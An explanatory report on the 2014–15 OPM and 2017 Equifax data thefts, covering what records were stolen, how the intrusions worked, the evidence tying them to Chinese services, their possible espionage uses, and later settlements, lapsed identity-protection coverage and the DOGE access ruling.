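# The OPM and Equifax data thefts, their reported use in espionage, and the risk to AI lab staff

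## Why would a spy service want millions of personal records?

In 2014 and 2015, intruders copied background investigation files covering 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages hiring and staff records for the federal government. In 2017, intruders took personal records on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a company that collects and sells data on people's borrowing and repayment. Most accounts attribute the OPM theft to China's civilian intelligence service, though China has denied responsibility. The United States charged four Chinese military officers with the Equifax theft.

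The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian spy service. It works largely through provincial departments, and most accounts of the OPM theft name the Jiangsu State Security Department. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own hackers. People who write about the two thefts often picture "China" holding both sets of records and searching them together, which would require the MSS and the PLA to share what they took. They may have done so, but that claim needs its own evidence.

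### Clearance files and credit files

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now does most of the vetting. DCSA's *Adjudications* defines eligibility as a finding that someone is "able and willing to safeguard" such information, at one of three levels: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. According to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office, an agency opens a case, investigators collect information on the applicant, and officials called adjudicators decide whether to grant access. Checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of cleared people at 4.5 million in October 2014, of whom 1.4 million held Top Secret clearances.

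The applicant fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86). *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015), a short paper written for Congress while the OPM investigation was still under way, describes a 127-page form. Applicants list ten years of home addresses and jobs, and a reference at each school they attended. They answer questions about foreign contacts and travel, debts and civil court cases, criminal charges, illegal drugs, drinking that has caused trouble at work or at home, and (with some exceptions) mental health treatment in the past seven years. They also give the Social Security number of a spouse or live-in partner. Investigators then add material such as credit checks, court records and summaries of interviews with relatives, colleagues and neighbours. A file can also hold tax returns and polygraph results, though Christensen could not tell from OPM's announcement whether the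 intruders got any of those. OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) confirms that some of the stolen records included interview findings.

The form is more valuable to an outsider than most personal data for two reasons. First, applicants have a strong incentive to tell the truth. The Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), a revision slightly later than the theft, warns that a knowingly false answer is a felony carrying up to five years in prison. Second, investigators look for weaknesses, and the instructions list "vulnerability to exploitation or coercion" among the things they ask about. The records would therefore save a foreign recruiter much of the work of finding the same weaknesses.

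Not all of the 21.5 million people affected had completed an SF-86, though. Some had filled in shorter forms for less sensitive jobs. The shortest, by Christensen's account, is eight pages long and asks about addresses over the past five years and drug use over the past year. Another 1.8 million had not applied for anything and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners.

The SF-86 remains in use. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the rollout of a replacement questionnaire had begun, with little more than 300 collected from April to June 2026.

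A credit bureau's files are narrower but cover far more people. Equifax is one of the three largest American bureaus, alongside Experian and TransUnion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023), their reports record how people have repaid mortgages, student loans, car loans and credit cards, and regularly include bankruptcies and debts in collection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit reporting company?* adds details such as credit limits, current balances and late payments. Lenders supply this information, so the files include people who have worked only for private companies and never applied for a government job. This is the most a thief could find at a bureau, and the 2017 intruders did not necessarily take all of it.

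### Four uses, and ordinary fraud

A spy service that goes after one person's file has usually picked that person first. In a bulk theft, it takes everything and works out later who is interesting. Most of the records will never matter to it. Based on clearance figures for October 2014, at most about a fifth of the 21.5 million people in the OPM files held a clearance then. But an intruder inside the network has little reason to stop and sort, and some searches, such as looking for names missing from a list that should contain them, only work on a nearly complete set.

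The service might use the records in four ways, which officials tend to group together. In HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, senior US officials described the OPM theft as an attempt to identify spies and to find people whom China might recruit or blackmail. Those are three different uses, with different victims.

Exposing an intelligence officer means discovering that someone who claims another job works for a spy agency. Many officers abroad live under official cover, posing as diplomats or other government employees. Another spy service can expose them, even if they have no secret vice or money trouble, by checking their cover story against records such as a staff list or fingerprints, which stay the same when the name on a passport changes. The OPM intruders took the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. James Clapper, who oversaw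 the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence from 2010 to 2017, called the exposure of people under cover "just one small example" of the theft's implications in testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016).

Intelligence officers call the first stage of recruitment spotting and assessing. They look for people with useful access, then for anything that might influence them, such as debts, disappointment at work, or family in the recruiter's country. At this stage they have not contacted or threatened anyone. A person who later accepts an offer may never learn that the recruiter found them through stolen records.

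Coercion means pressuring someone with threats, such as to reveal a secret, wreck a career or harm relatives. Clapper mentioned it alongside recruitment when he told the senators that foreign services could target a person, or their family, co-workers and neighbours, "for extortion or recruiting purposes". The same fact can serve either purpose. A service that learns of a gambling debt can offer to pay it or threaten to tell the person's employer. But a threat works only if the person fears it, and it creates an unwilling agent with a motive to confess, while an offer of money avoids both problems.

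A spy service can also use the records to gain a person's access through impersonation, which depends little on that person's loyalty. An intruder who knows the names of someone's colleagues, old classmates and referees can write an email that seems to come from one of them, a technique known as spear-phishing. Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, predicted in PBS's *Officials say second hack exposed military intel data* that China would use the records for "the mother of all spear-phishing attacks". The OPM intruders also took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms, some of which may work on other accounts because people reuse passwords.

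The distinction between these matters mostly for judging evidence. If a government recalls an officer because it fears the officer's cover has failed, that is not evidence that anyone has been blackmailed, and a successful phishing email is not evidence of recruitment.

The thieves may instead have wanted money, which is a more ordinary explanation than the other four. Someone with a Social Security number and the matching birth date and address can try to take out a loan in another person's name, and Clapper described to the same committee the online markets where criminals trade stolen personal and financial data. OPM's advice to the people affected dealt largely with identity theft, phishing and passwords. Fraud is a sensible first guess for any theft of personal data, and the obvious one when the target is a credit bureau.

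Fraud tends to leave traces because criminals have to sell the records or use them. Batches turn up on markets, and victims find accounts they never opened. If years pass and none of this happens, espionage becomes a more likely motive. But the absence of fraud cannot show which of the four uses a spy service had in mind, or whether it carried out any of them.

### Why officials called it fair game

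American intelligence chiefs showed little moral objection to the OPM theft. At a conference in June 2015, Clapper named China as the leading suspect and said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He added that the United States would not "hesitate for a minute" if it had the same opportunity. Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* has both remarks in context. Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency and the CIA, went further in a Washington Post report that SBS republished as *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game in espionage*. He said that he did not blame the Chinese "at all", and that as head of the NSA he would have done the same without needing White House permission.

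The United States distinguishes political espionage from commercial espionage, though other countries may not. Political espionage means spying on a government to learn its secrets, which nearly every capable state does. The United States says it does not practise commercial espionage, which means stealing company secrets to help one's own firms. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers over alleged hacks of US Steel, Westinghouse and other companies. After the OPM theft, the Obama administration chose not to formally blame China. One security official quoted in the SBS report worried about where indictments would lead, asking, "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?"

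Clapper made the same point with his other well-known line, that people in glass houses shouldn't throw stones. Accounts sometimes confuse the occasions on which he used it. *Top Intelligence Officials Warn Against Growing Threat Of Cyberattacks* (Welna, 2015) reports that on 10 September 2015 he applied it to the general question of which intrusions should trigger sanctions. HeraldNet ties its use on 29 September to OPM, but the hearing transcript shows Clapper answering a senator who had asked about Chinese fighter jets that resembled American ones. John McCain, the chairman, was appalled and said, "So, it's okay for them to steal our secrets that are most important". Clapper replied that he had not called it a good thing, only said that both countries did it. A few minutes later, he said that he would class the OPM affair as "theft or espionage" and would not necessarily call it an attack.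 *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (C4ISRNET, 2017) shows that by January 2017 he was applying the glass-houses line to OPM directly.

There is a decent argument against the old tolerance of spying, which developed when spying happened on a much smaller scale. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, pointed out in the SBS report that Cold War spies risked arrest or expulsion, which somewhat limited how much spying went on. A hacker in Beijing runs no such risk and can take millions of files. Clapper partly agreed, since he also said repeatedly that such thefts would continue until the United States found a way to deter them.

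The Equifax theft fits poorly into the distinction between espionage for intelligence and theft for commercial gain. The victim was a company, but if the thieves wanted the records for intelligence work, they were not seeking commercial advantage. Motive also mattered in the executive order that President Obama signed in April 2015, which allowed sanctions for stealing Americans' personal data "for profit".

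### The disagreement about harm

Hayden did not blame the Chinese for the OPM theft, but he said of the stolen files, "There's no fixing it". He thought they would stay useful until the people in them had aged out. Joel Brenner, once the NSA's senior counsel, called them "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". Both quotations appear in the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had every reason to choose alarming ones for security-awareness material. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, puts the damage at "more than a generation" in its subtitle. But its key findings concern OPM's negligence and misleading statements, and none describes a use of the data.

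Other experts expected much less harm. They accepted that a foreign service had the files but doubted it could do much with them.

The public record does not settle the matter. Associated Press' *Intelligence chief* (2015) reports that in September 2015 Clapper was deeply worried that someone would use the data to expose or blackmail American operatives, but that the United States had seen no sign of it. That was only months after OPM found the intrusion, too early for the absence of cases to be strong evidence. Cases may also stay secret for much longer, because both sides have reasons to keep quiet. A service that has recruited someone with the help of a stolen file will not advertise it, and a government that catches the recruit may not want to reveal how. The Obama administration would not publish its evidence on who had broken in, for fear of exposing its own methods. The lack of confirmed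 cases is therefore weaker support for the sceptics than it seems. The same secrecy means that claims of lasting damage rest heavily on officials who could not, or would not, show their evidence.

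## What was taken from the Office of Personnel Management, and by whom?

The intruders took most of the records in 2014, but people usually call this the 2015 OPM breach because OPM announced it in June and July 2015. OPM first noticed this theft on 15 April 2015, about eight months after the intruders took the background investigation files.

### Two intrusions, one of them missed

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* dates the earliest known access to July 2012. Investigators learned this only in 2015, from malware they found on the network. They will probably never know what the intruders did for about the next 17 months, because OPM kept too few logs of network activity. A committee staffer quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) compared the missing logs to missing security-camera footage.

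On 20 March 2014, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The two agencies decided to watch the intruder for a while to learn what they could. Meanwhile, the intruder took manuals and other documents about the systems that held background investigation data. These documents were not personal files, but a witness told the committee that they would help anyone who came back for those files, because the documents might contain account names, machine names and network addresses.

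The intruder then loaded software that records keystrokes onto the computers of several database administrators, and was getting close to the background files. OPM expelled the intruder on 27 May 2014, in an operation it called the "Big Bang". But according to Krebs on Security (2016), a news site on computer crime, someone else had logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. This person installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to return. OPM was busy with the first intruder and did not notice.

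The House committee's staff called the expelled intruder Hacker X1 and the undetected one Hacker X2, though each may have been a team. X2's work may have begun before the login of 7 May, because the committee's timeline dates the first evidence of that intrusion to December 2013.

In June 2014, X2 reached the servers that supported background investigations, and probably OPM's mainframe. The most precise dates for what followed come from a timeline with the seals of OPM and the Department of Homeland Security, which the trade publication FCW obtained and described in *The OPM breach details you haven't seen*. X2 began copying the background files on 3 July and continued into August. In October it moved to an Interior Department data centre that housed OPM's personnel records, and it copied those on 15 December. It copied the fingerprints on or around 26 March 2015.

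In July 2014, after press reports about the earlier intrusion, OPM acknowledged that someone had taken material but assured the public that it included no personally identifiable information. That was not quite right, since the intruder who took the manuals had also taken names and partial Social Security numbers for some contractors. X2 was copying the background files that same month.

OPM discovered the intrusion with a tool it had installed in December 2014 to decrypt traffic on its network. On 15 April 2015, the tool picked up odd encrypted traffic, and a contractor on OPM's security team raised the alarm. According to the House Oversight Committee, the sales demonstration by a company called CyTech that another account credits with the discovery took place six days later, on 21 April. US-CERT then searched old network records and found traces of the December copying. According to the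 FCW timeline, OPM had evicted the intruders by 24 April and confirmed on 30 April that their malware was gone. A former Homeland Security official who saw the document thought this was rather quick, and said it is harder to be sure that hackers are gone than to be sure that their malware is.

Nextgov reports that at the time of the theft, 99 percent of users could log in to OPM's network with only a password, although federal rules had long required a second form of identification. The committee's Republican staff concluded that enforcing this rule properly could have delayed or limited the theft. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support their report. He thought it was too lenient on contractors, given that the intruder had logged in with a contractor's credentials. Both points seem fair. Nobody has established how the intruder got those credentials, but a stolen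 password would have been much less useful if the login had also required an identity card.

### The overlapping counts, and who was missing

OPM announced the losses in stages, and the numbers overlap.

| What the intruders copied | People | When they copied it | When OPM announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigation files | 21.5 million | July to August 2014 | 9 July 2015 |
| Personnel records | 4.2 million | December 2014 | 4 June 2015 |
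| Fingerprints | 5.6 million | About 26 March 2015 | 9 July 2015, as 1.1 million |

According to a notice to agencies from ISOO (2015), the office that oversees the government's handling of classified information, about 3.6 million people had both a background file and a personnel record in the stolen data. Counting them once gives a total of 22.1 million people. The stolen fingerprints don't change this total because they belonged to people who already had background files. OPM later raised its fingerprint count from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

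The personnel records held the names, birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers of current and former federal employees, but not of contractors' staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) also lists job assignments, performance ratings and training. The more revealing background investigation files included contractors, military personnel, veterans and job applicants as well. OPM considered it "highly likely" that the theft affected anyone it had investigated since 2000, and less likely that it affected people investigated only before then. It found no evidence that the intruders had reached its separate systems for payroll, health and retirement records.

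The figure of 21.5 million covers only people whose Social Security numbers were in the background files, so it leaves out most of the parents, siblings, friends and foreign acquaintances whom applicants had named. OPM argued that these people faced little extra risk of identity theft because their names and addresses were often already in online directories. That is reasonable as advice about fraud, but a directory does not show that someone's brother has a security clearance, and a foreign intelligence service would care more about that connection than about the address.

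The CIA's own staff were the most important group missing from the files. Krebs on Security explains that the CIA ran its own background checks instead of using OPM. The intelligence agencies also kept a separate database of clearance holders, called Scattered Castles. The Congressional Research Service reports that OPM had tried to take over this database, and that the agencies refused because they feared a merged system would be easier to hack. US officials said that the theft had not affected Scattered Castles. By 2014, OPM had begun sending information on active clearances to Scattered Castles, but it was unclear whether OPM received any information from it.

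Some CIA officers may still have appeared in the stolen files. An officer who had previously served in the military or worked for another agency could well have had an OPM file from that time. The absence of other officers' files may also have been useful to anyone searching for missing names.

The intruders may also have changed records as well as copying them. Someone in the intelligence community asked Brian Krebs why nobody was considering whether the hackers had granted clearances to people they had already recruited. Krebs had not heard a good answer. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of altered files, though it noted that some people thought the intruders had been able to alter or invent them. With so many logs missing, tampering would be hard to rule out completely.

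### The evidence that points to China

The House report did not name a country. "The report doesn't attribute or attempt to attribute exactly who these nefarious actors were", said Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, who would say only that the hack came from overseas. The report did name two hacking groups, saying that Axiom was probably behind the intrusion found in March 2014 and Deep Panda behind the thefts found in April 2015. Security companies invent such names for sets of intrusions that seem to be the work of the same people. The names do not correspond to known organisations, and companies often disagree about where one group ends and another begins.

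Federal News Network reports that the committee relied on the malware it found and on similarities with earlier hacks that others had already linked to these groups. The main clue pointing to Axiom was a malware family called Hikit, which Identity Week ties to the July 2012 access. The Register (2016) describes Axiom as the only group that used Hikit. If that is right, Hikit is decent evidence that Axiom broke in. It does not show whom Axiom worked for, so the committee depended on security firms such as Novetta and CrowdStrike, which had linked both groups to China. Hikit is also mainly evidence about the earlier intruder, who took the manuals, and much weaker evidence about who took the background files.

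Associated Press' *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (2016) quotes the committee as saying that the two intrusions "appear to be connected and possibly coordinated". The committee thought so because the intruders had the same target, similar skill and similar timing. It would be a strange coincidence if one group had stolen a guide to the systems and an unrelated group had stolen data from them a few months later. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the committee worded its conclusion cautiously.

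The intruders controlled their malware through web addresses that looked as if they belonged to OPM. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Captain America,’ ‘Iron Man’ behind OPM hack* (2016), someone registered opmsecurity.org in April 2014 under the name Steve Rogers, who is Captain America in the Marvel comics, and opmlearning.org in July under the name Tony Stark, who is Iron Man. Some accounts, including the Examiner's, treat these as two hackers, one whom OPM caught and one who completed the theft. The committee's timeline contradicts this, because malware on OPM's network was still contacting the Captain America domain in March 2015, ten months after the expulsion. The domains show that someone prepared the operation specifically for OPM. The superhero names are well known but are weak evidence of who the intruders were, because although hacking groups linked to China habitually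 use such names, anyone can register a domain under one.

The link to Anthem, a large American health insurer, is more informative. Intruders stole about 78 million people's records from Anthem in a theft that became known in early 2015. iTnews' *OPM hack linked to attack on US insurer Anthem* reports, citing people close to the investigation, that the malware in both thefts was signed with the same certificate, stolen from DTOPTOOLZ, a small Korean software company. Software companies use such certificates to mark their programs as safe to install. Signing a program requires the company's secret key, so two intrusions that used the same stolen certificate were probably carried out by the same team, or at least by teams with the same supplier. The same people said that only a few Chinese hacking teams had used the malware, which is called Sakula.

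The security company ThreatConnect saw a wider pattern. Intruders had also broken into USIS, another contractor that did background checks, and several insurers in the Blue Cross Blue Shield association, which provides health cover to federal workers. Much of this fits an effort to collect data on government employees, but the insurers are weaker evidence for it than the contractors. Security Boulevard's *China Targeting USG Employees Via Anthem Hack* puts the number of government employees in the insurer Anthem's records at 4 million, or about one in twenty of the people in them. A thief who wanted insurance records for some other reason would have taken their data too.

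The sources also disagree about whether the same group carried out both thefts. The Register reports that people thought Deep Panda was linked to the Anthem theft, but Dark Reading reports that the House committee attributed it to a different group. Both accounts of the malware could be correct if several Chinese teams got their tools from one source. Shared malware would then be good evidence that China was responsible, but poor evidence of which Chinese office was involved.

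In 2019, the United States charged two Chinese nationals over the Anthem theft. In 2017, the FBI had arrested another Chinese national, Yu Pingan, at Los Angeles airport, where Yu had arrived for a conference. eWeek reports that the charges against Yu concerned attacks on American companies with the Sakula malware, although accounts often describe Yu as the person who supplied the malware for the OPM theft. In one attack, between December 2012 and January 2013, the attackers infected a company's website so that it passed malicious code to visitors from 377 American internet addresses. Yu pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking and was sentenced in February 2019 to time already served. Yu then returned to China and was teaching at a government-run school in Shanghai by the end of that year.

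The case shows that US investigators had traced a Chinese supplier of Sakula, which strengthens the link between that malware and China. But it does not establish that Yu took part in the OPM theft or knew about it. Yu pleaded guilty over attacks on companies, and that plea is not evidence of who ordered an attack on the government.

The evidence is weaker on which Chinese service was responsible. China Digital Times' *China Says U.S. OPM Hack Not State-Sponsored* reports that security analysts and unnamed US officials blamed the MSS, but the Associated Press described Deep Panda as a group with links to the Chinese military. Around that time the MSS was reportedly taking over some of the PLA's hacking, which might explain why old group names pointed to the wrong service. It also means those names can't reliably identify the service responsible.

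The case against the Jiangsu State Security Department is the hardest to check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jiangsu Province Ministry of State Security (JSSD)* reports that the Nanjing-based department had targeted American and European aviation since at least 2010 to steal trade secrets, but it does not mention OPM. US prosecutors have charged several of the department's officers over the aviation campaign. Some accounts name Jiangsu as the culprit in the OPM theft, and they may be right, since the department had a record of hacking foreign targets. But the public evidence for a Chinese state operation is much stronger than the public evidence for Jiangsu's involvement, so the department's role is not an established fact.

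Public statements by American officials were cautious too. The day before Clapper called China the leading suspect, Admiral Michael Rogers, who then ran the NSA, declined to discuss who was responsible, saying that this was "a process that we're working through on the policy side". His answer suggests that the decision about whom to name was partly diplomatic. The Congressional Research Service thought criminal charges unlikely because American officials appeared to see the theft as political espionage, so the lack of an OPM indictment does not imply that the government lacked evidence. But without an indictment, prosecutors never had to set out their evidence in public, as they did over Equifax.

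### China's answer

China at first avoided saying whether it was responsible. In June 2015, its Foreign Ministry called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". The Congressional Research Service noted that this was not an explicit denial. In July, the ministry asked for an end to "groundless accusations" and pointed out that Chinese law prohibits hacking.

By December 2015 China had a different explanation. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that an investigation had found the theft to be criminal, not state-sponsored. Chew (2015), in *China Says It Wasn’t Behind the Massive U.S. Government Hack*, reports that this finding emerged from talks on cybercrime between the two governments in Washington. China did not explain the criminals' motive or say whether they had operated from China, and Xinhua did not report whether the US government agreed.

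The usual signs of fraud were scarce. In July 2015, the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had found OPM data for sale. Sellers in underground markets had advertised stolen records as OPM's, but investigators showed that the records came from somewhere else. *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, an entry by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, does mention employees who reported fraudulent charges and false tax filings that could credibly have come from the theft. Among 22 million people, though, many would have suffered identity theft over the following years even without the OPM theft. China's account is possible, but very little evidence supports it.

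### Resignations, compensation and expired protection

Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, resigned on 10 July 2015, the day after the agency announced the figure of 21.5 million. Donna Seymour, its chief information officer, left in February 2016, two days before the House committee was due to question her. Chaffetz had called for her removal at least five times. Cummings thought the criticism of her was unfair.

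Workers affected by the theft sued, and in 2022 the government agreed to a $63 million settlement. Claimants had to show that the theft had cost them money, and each successful claim paid between $700 and $10,000. Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) reports that the government paid $4.8 million to slightly more than 5,000 people and that the remaining $58.2 million went back to the Treasury. The low total may partly reflect how hard it is to trace a fraud to one theft among many. It is also some evidence against the idea that criminals took the files for profit.

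The government spent far more on protecting people from fraud. OPM first offered three years of credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, which Congress then extended to ten years, with up to $5 million of cover per person. The two contracts for the service were together worth up to $756 million. The Government Accountability Office said the level of insurance was probably unnecessary. The service did little to protect against espionage, because credit monitoring can reveal a fraudulent loan in someone's name but not that a foreign service has read their file.

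Nextgov reported in May 2026 that OPM had considered extending the ten years of coverage but decided against it, citing the high cost and "the very low level of claims in recent years". Coverage ended for each person ten years after they enrolled, and OPM planned to close the programme on 30 September 2026. In August, Senator Mark Warner and Eleanor Holmes Norton, who represents Washington, D.C., in the House, introduced a bill to provide lifetime coverage. CyberScoop reports that it would cover about 4.2 million federal employees, a small part of the group that qualified for the original coverage. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by 30 September.

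### The dispute over DOGE's access

A separate dispute over access to OPM's records began in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team the Trump administration set up to cut costs and modernise government technology, received access to OPM systems holding records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. Unions and federal employees sued that February, arguing that the access broke the Privacy Act, which limits how agencies share personal records.

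Their case drew directly on the earlier theft. In *Declaration of Bruce Schneier in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Schneier (2025), a well-known writer on computer security, argued that OPM had dropped basic precautions, such as giving people only the access their work requires and preventing any one person from making critical changes alone. He warned that people with full administrative access can edit the records of what they have done, which would make misuse very hard to detect. This is a serious concern at an agency that could not reconstruct 17 months of an earlier intrusion. Schneier was not a neutral witness, however, as he disclosed that he was on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the workers. His account of what DOGE staff had done also relies largely on press reports and letters from members of Congress.

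Judge Denise Cote issued a preliminary order in the workers' favour in June 2025 and ruled for them on 20 October 2026. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that she found OPM had no credible reason to grant the access, since earlier modernisation projects had not needed personal information. According to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026), 20 people had received administrator-level permissions without the required privacy training. The government argued that the case no longer mattered because OPM had new procedures and the temporary DOGE organisation had closed in July 2026. Cote disagreed because, in her view, the closure made it less likely that OPM would do the same again but did not rule it out.

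The ruling concerns access that OPM granted to people inside the government, and does not find that a foreign service obtained anything as a result. Cote has yet to decide on a remedy. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still want any copies that DOGE staff may have kept to be deleted.

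## What was taken from Equifax, and how strong is the case against the Chinese military?

The Equifax intruders got in through a website where people could dispute mistakes in their credit reports. They spent about 76 days inside the company's network, from 13 May 2017 to the end of July, and copied the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of nearly half the people in the United States. They apparently did not get the credit reports, which limits what a spy service could learn from the stolen data.

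### A missed update and an expired certificate

The dispute website ran on Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. On 7 March 2017, Apache announced a flaw in some versions that let outsiders run commands on a server, and US-CERT sent a warning the next day. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), which relies largely on Equifax's own account, the company forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and left out the people responsible for this website. Equifax scanned its network about a week later but failed to find the flaw.

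Unidentified outsiders found it sooner, on 10 March, when they scanned Equifax's systems, broke into the server behind the dispute website and checked that they could run commands there. They took no data. Equifax treats this as a separate incident from the theft that began in May, and it is unclear whether the two sets of intruders were connected.

The May intruders installed web shells, which are scripts that let someone control a server remotely. They then searched the three databases the website used and found unencrypted usernames and passwords. The intruders used these to get into 48 unrelated databases, because Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another. Equifax also had not limited how often a user could query them, and the intruders ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data.

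The criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020) give the most detailed account of how the intruders took the data. They first listed database table and column names and sampled a few records. When they found something useful, they saved the results to temporary files, compressed them and split them into smaller pieces to download. Around 10 July, one of the intruders packed 49 directories into a single archive, cut it into 600-megabyte segments and sent them to a server in the Netherlands. The intruders deleted archives from Equifax's network after downloading them. They also sent their commands through encrypted connections that Equifax already used, so the traffic looked routine.

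Equifax had installed a device to inspect its network traffic, but it could not read encrypted traffic because a digital certificate it needed had expired. GAO dates the expiry to about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that Equifax went 19 months without renewing the certificate. Either way, the device missed the entire theft. On 29 July, staff replaced the certificate during routine checks, and an administrator then noticed commands that did not belong in the traffic. Equifax took the website offline the next day and notified the FBI on 2 August.

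Equifax did not tell the public about the breach until 7 September, 40 days after discovering it. The company said it had needed the time to work out how much the intruders had taken. In July 2019, it agreed to a settlement with federal regulators and most states that included $300 million to compensate victims and $275 million for the states and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The House committee's Republican staff called the breach "entirely preventable". That seems right, since Equifax had two months' warning of the flaw. The missed update let the intruders in, but the theft grew so large because they could read stored passwords and move freely between databases. A different flaw in the same website could have led to a similar theft.

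Equifax kept good logs, and the intruders had not erased them. The logs recorded the commands used to retrieve data, so investigators could reconstruct much of the theft. Estimates of what was taken from Equifax are therefore more reliable than some of the conclusions about OPM, where months of logs were missing.

### Identity details, but apparently no credit histories

Equifax first said the theft affected 143 million Americans, then raised the figure to 145.5 million. In March 2018, it added 2.4 million people whose names and partial driver's licence details the intruders had copied, for a total of about 147.9 million. The indictment's figure of 145 million people is roughly the number of stolen Social Security numbers.

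Equifax's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing with the US securities regulator, breaks the American records down by type of information. These are the main entries:

| Information stolen | Americans affected |
|---|---|
| Names and birth dates | 146.6 million for each |
| Social Security numbers | 145.5 million |
| Addresses | 99 million |
| Gender | 27.3 million |
| Telephone numbers | 20.3 million |
| Driver's licence numbers, some of them partial | 17.6 million |
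| Email addresses | 1.8 million |
| Payment card numbers with expiry dates | 209,000 |

The intruders also took documents that about 182,000 people had uploaded to the dispute website. These included images of 38,000 driver's licences, 12,000 Social Security or taxpayer cards and 3,200 passports or passport cards. A further 3,000 images showed other official documents, such as military and state identity cards.

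Equifax estimated in October 2017 that the theft affected 15.2 million people in Britain, of whom 693,665 had sensitive personal data exposed. The Canadian total was just under 20,000. American documents put the number of victims outside the United States at nearly a million, presumably because they leave out most of the 15.2 million in Britain.

Equifax's list does not include what a person owes or whether they pay on time. The company reported that its forensic experts had found no evidence that the intruders reached its core databases on consumer credit, employment and income, or commercial credit. In *Written Testimony of Mark Begor* (2019), its chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that there was no evidence the intruders had reached "the financial credit report information of any consumer".

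Equifax had an interest in saying so, since regulators were investigating it and customers were suing. Its list may also be incomplete, because it covers only the columns that investigators could convert to a common format. Still, the claim is probably true, because it rests on surviving logs and on work by Mandiant, an outside security company. Prosecutors had reason to make the theft sound serious, and they did not allege that anyone took credit histories either. But they depended on Equifax's cooperation, so their silence is not fully independent confirmation.

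The intruders did get some financial information. They took the 209,000 card numbers, but not the security codes, because that database field was empty. Some of the uploaded documents probably described people's debts, since people used the website to contest errors in their credit reports. But only about one in 800 of the Americans affected had uploaded anything.

The stolen records would mainly help a foreign intelligence service confirm a person's identity and match that person to entries in other datasets. They could remain useful for a long time, because people rarely change their Social Security numbers and never change their birth dates. But the service could not simply search them for people who had fallen behind on a mortgage or for everyone who worked at a particular company, so describing the stolen data as a catalogue of Americans in debt goes well beyond the evidence.

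### Nine charges and no trial

A federal grand jury in Atlanta charged Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei in an indictment filed under seal on 28 January 2020. Attorney General William Barr announced the indictment on 10 February. Prosecutors allege that the four lived in Beijing and belonged to the 54th Research Institute, part of the PLA.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* lists the nine counts. Three allege conspiracies to commit computer fraud, economic espionage and wire fraud (fraud carried out over electronic communications). Two concern breaking into Equifax's computers and damaging them. One is for economic espionage itself, and three are for wire fraud, each based on a command sent to an Equifax server in early July 2017.

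The evidence in the indictment is mostly internet addresses. Prosecutors allege that the intruders used about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries to hide their location, yet sent most of their queries directly from two addresses in China. Sending them directly was odd after that effort to hide, and may just have been careless. An address in China does not identify the person using it, since someone elsewhere could rent or hijack a Chinese server.

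Prosecutors allege individual acts by three of the defendants. Wang allegedly used two Chinese IP addresses involved in the intrusion repeatedly, and queried a database through one of them between 20 and 22 July. Xu allegedly explored the dispute website from another Chinese IP address on 7 and 9 July, and Liu allegedly opened a web shell through a server in Singapore on 30 July. The indictment accuses Wu only of acting together with the others.

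Prosecutors did not explain how they identified the individual hackers, or how they connected the four to the 54th Research Institute. David Bowdich, then the FBI's deputy director, gave a rough outline of the investigation at the press conference, printed in Rev's *Transcript* (2020). Investigators began with no more than 40 internet addresses and a handful of malicious programs. They went through network logs and copies of computers, analysed the malware, and used "legal process", which usually means subpoenas and warrants, to trace the hackers' digital footprint. The hackers had obtained servers through companies that resell hosting, so rental records would have been a natural place to look, but Bowdich did not say whether the FBI found the names this way.

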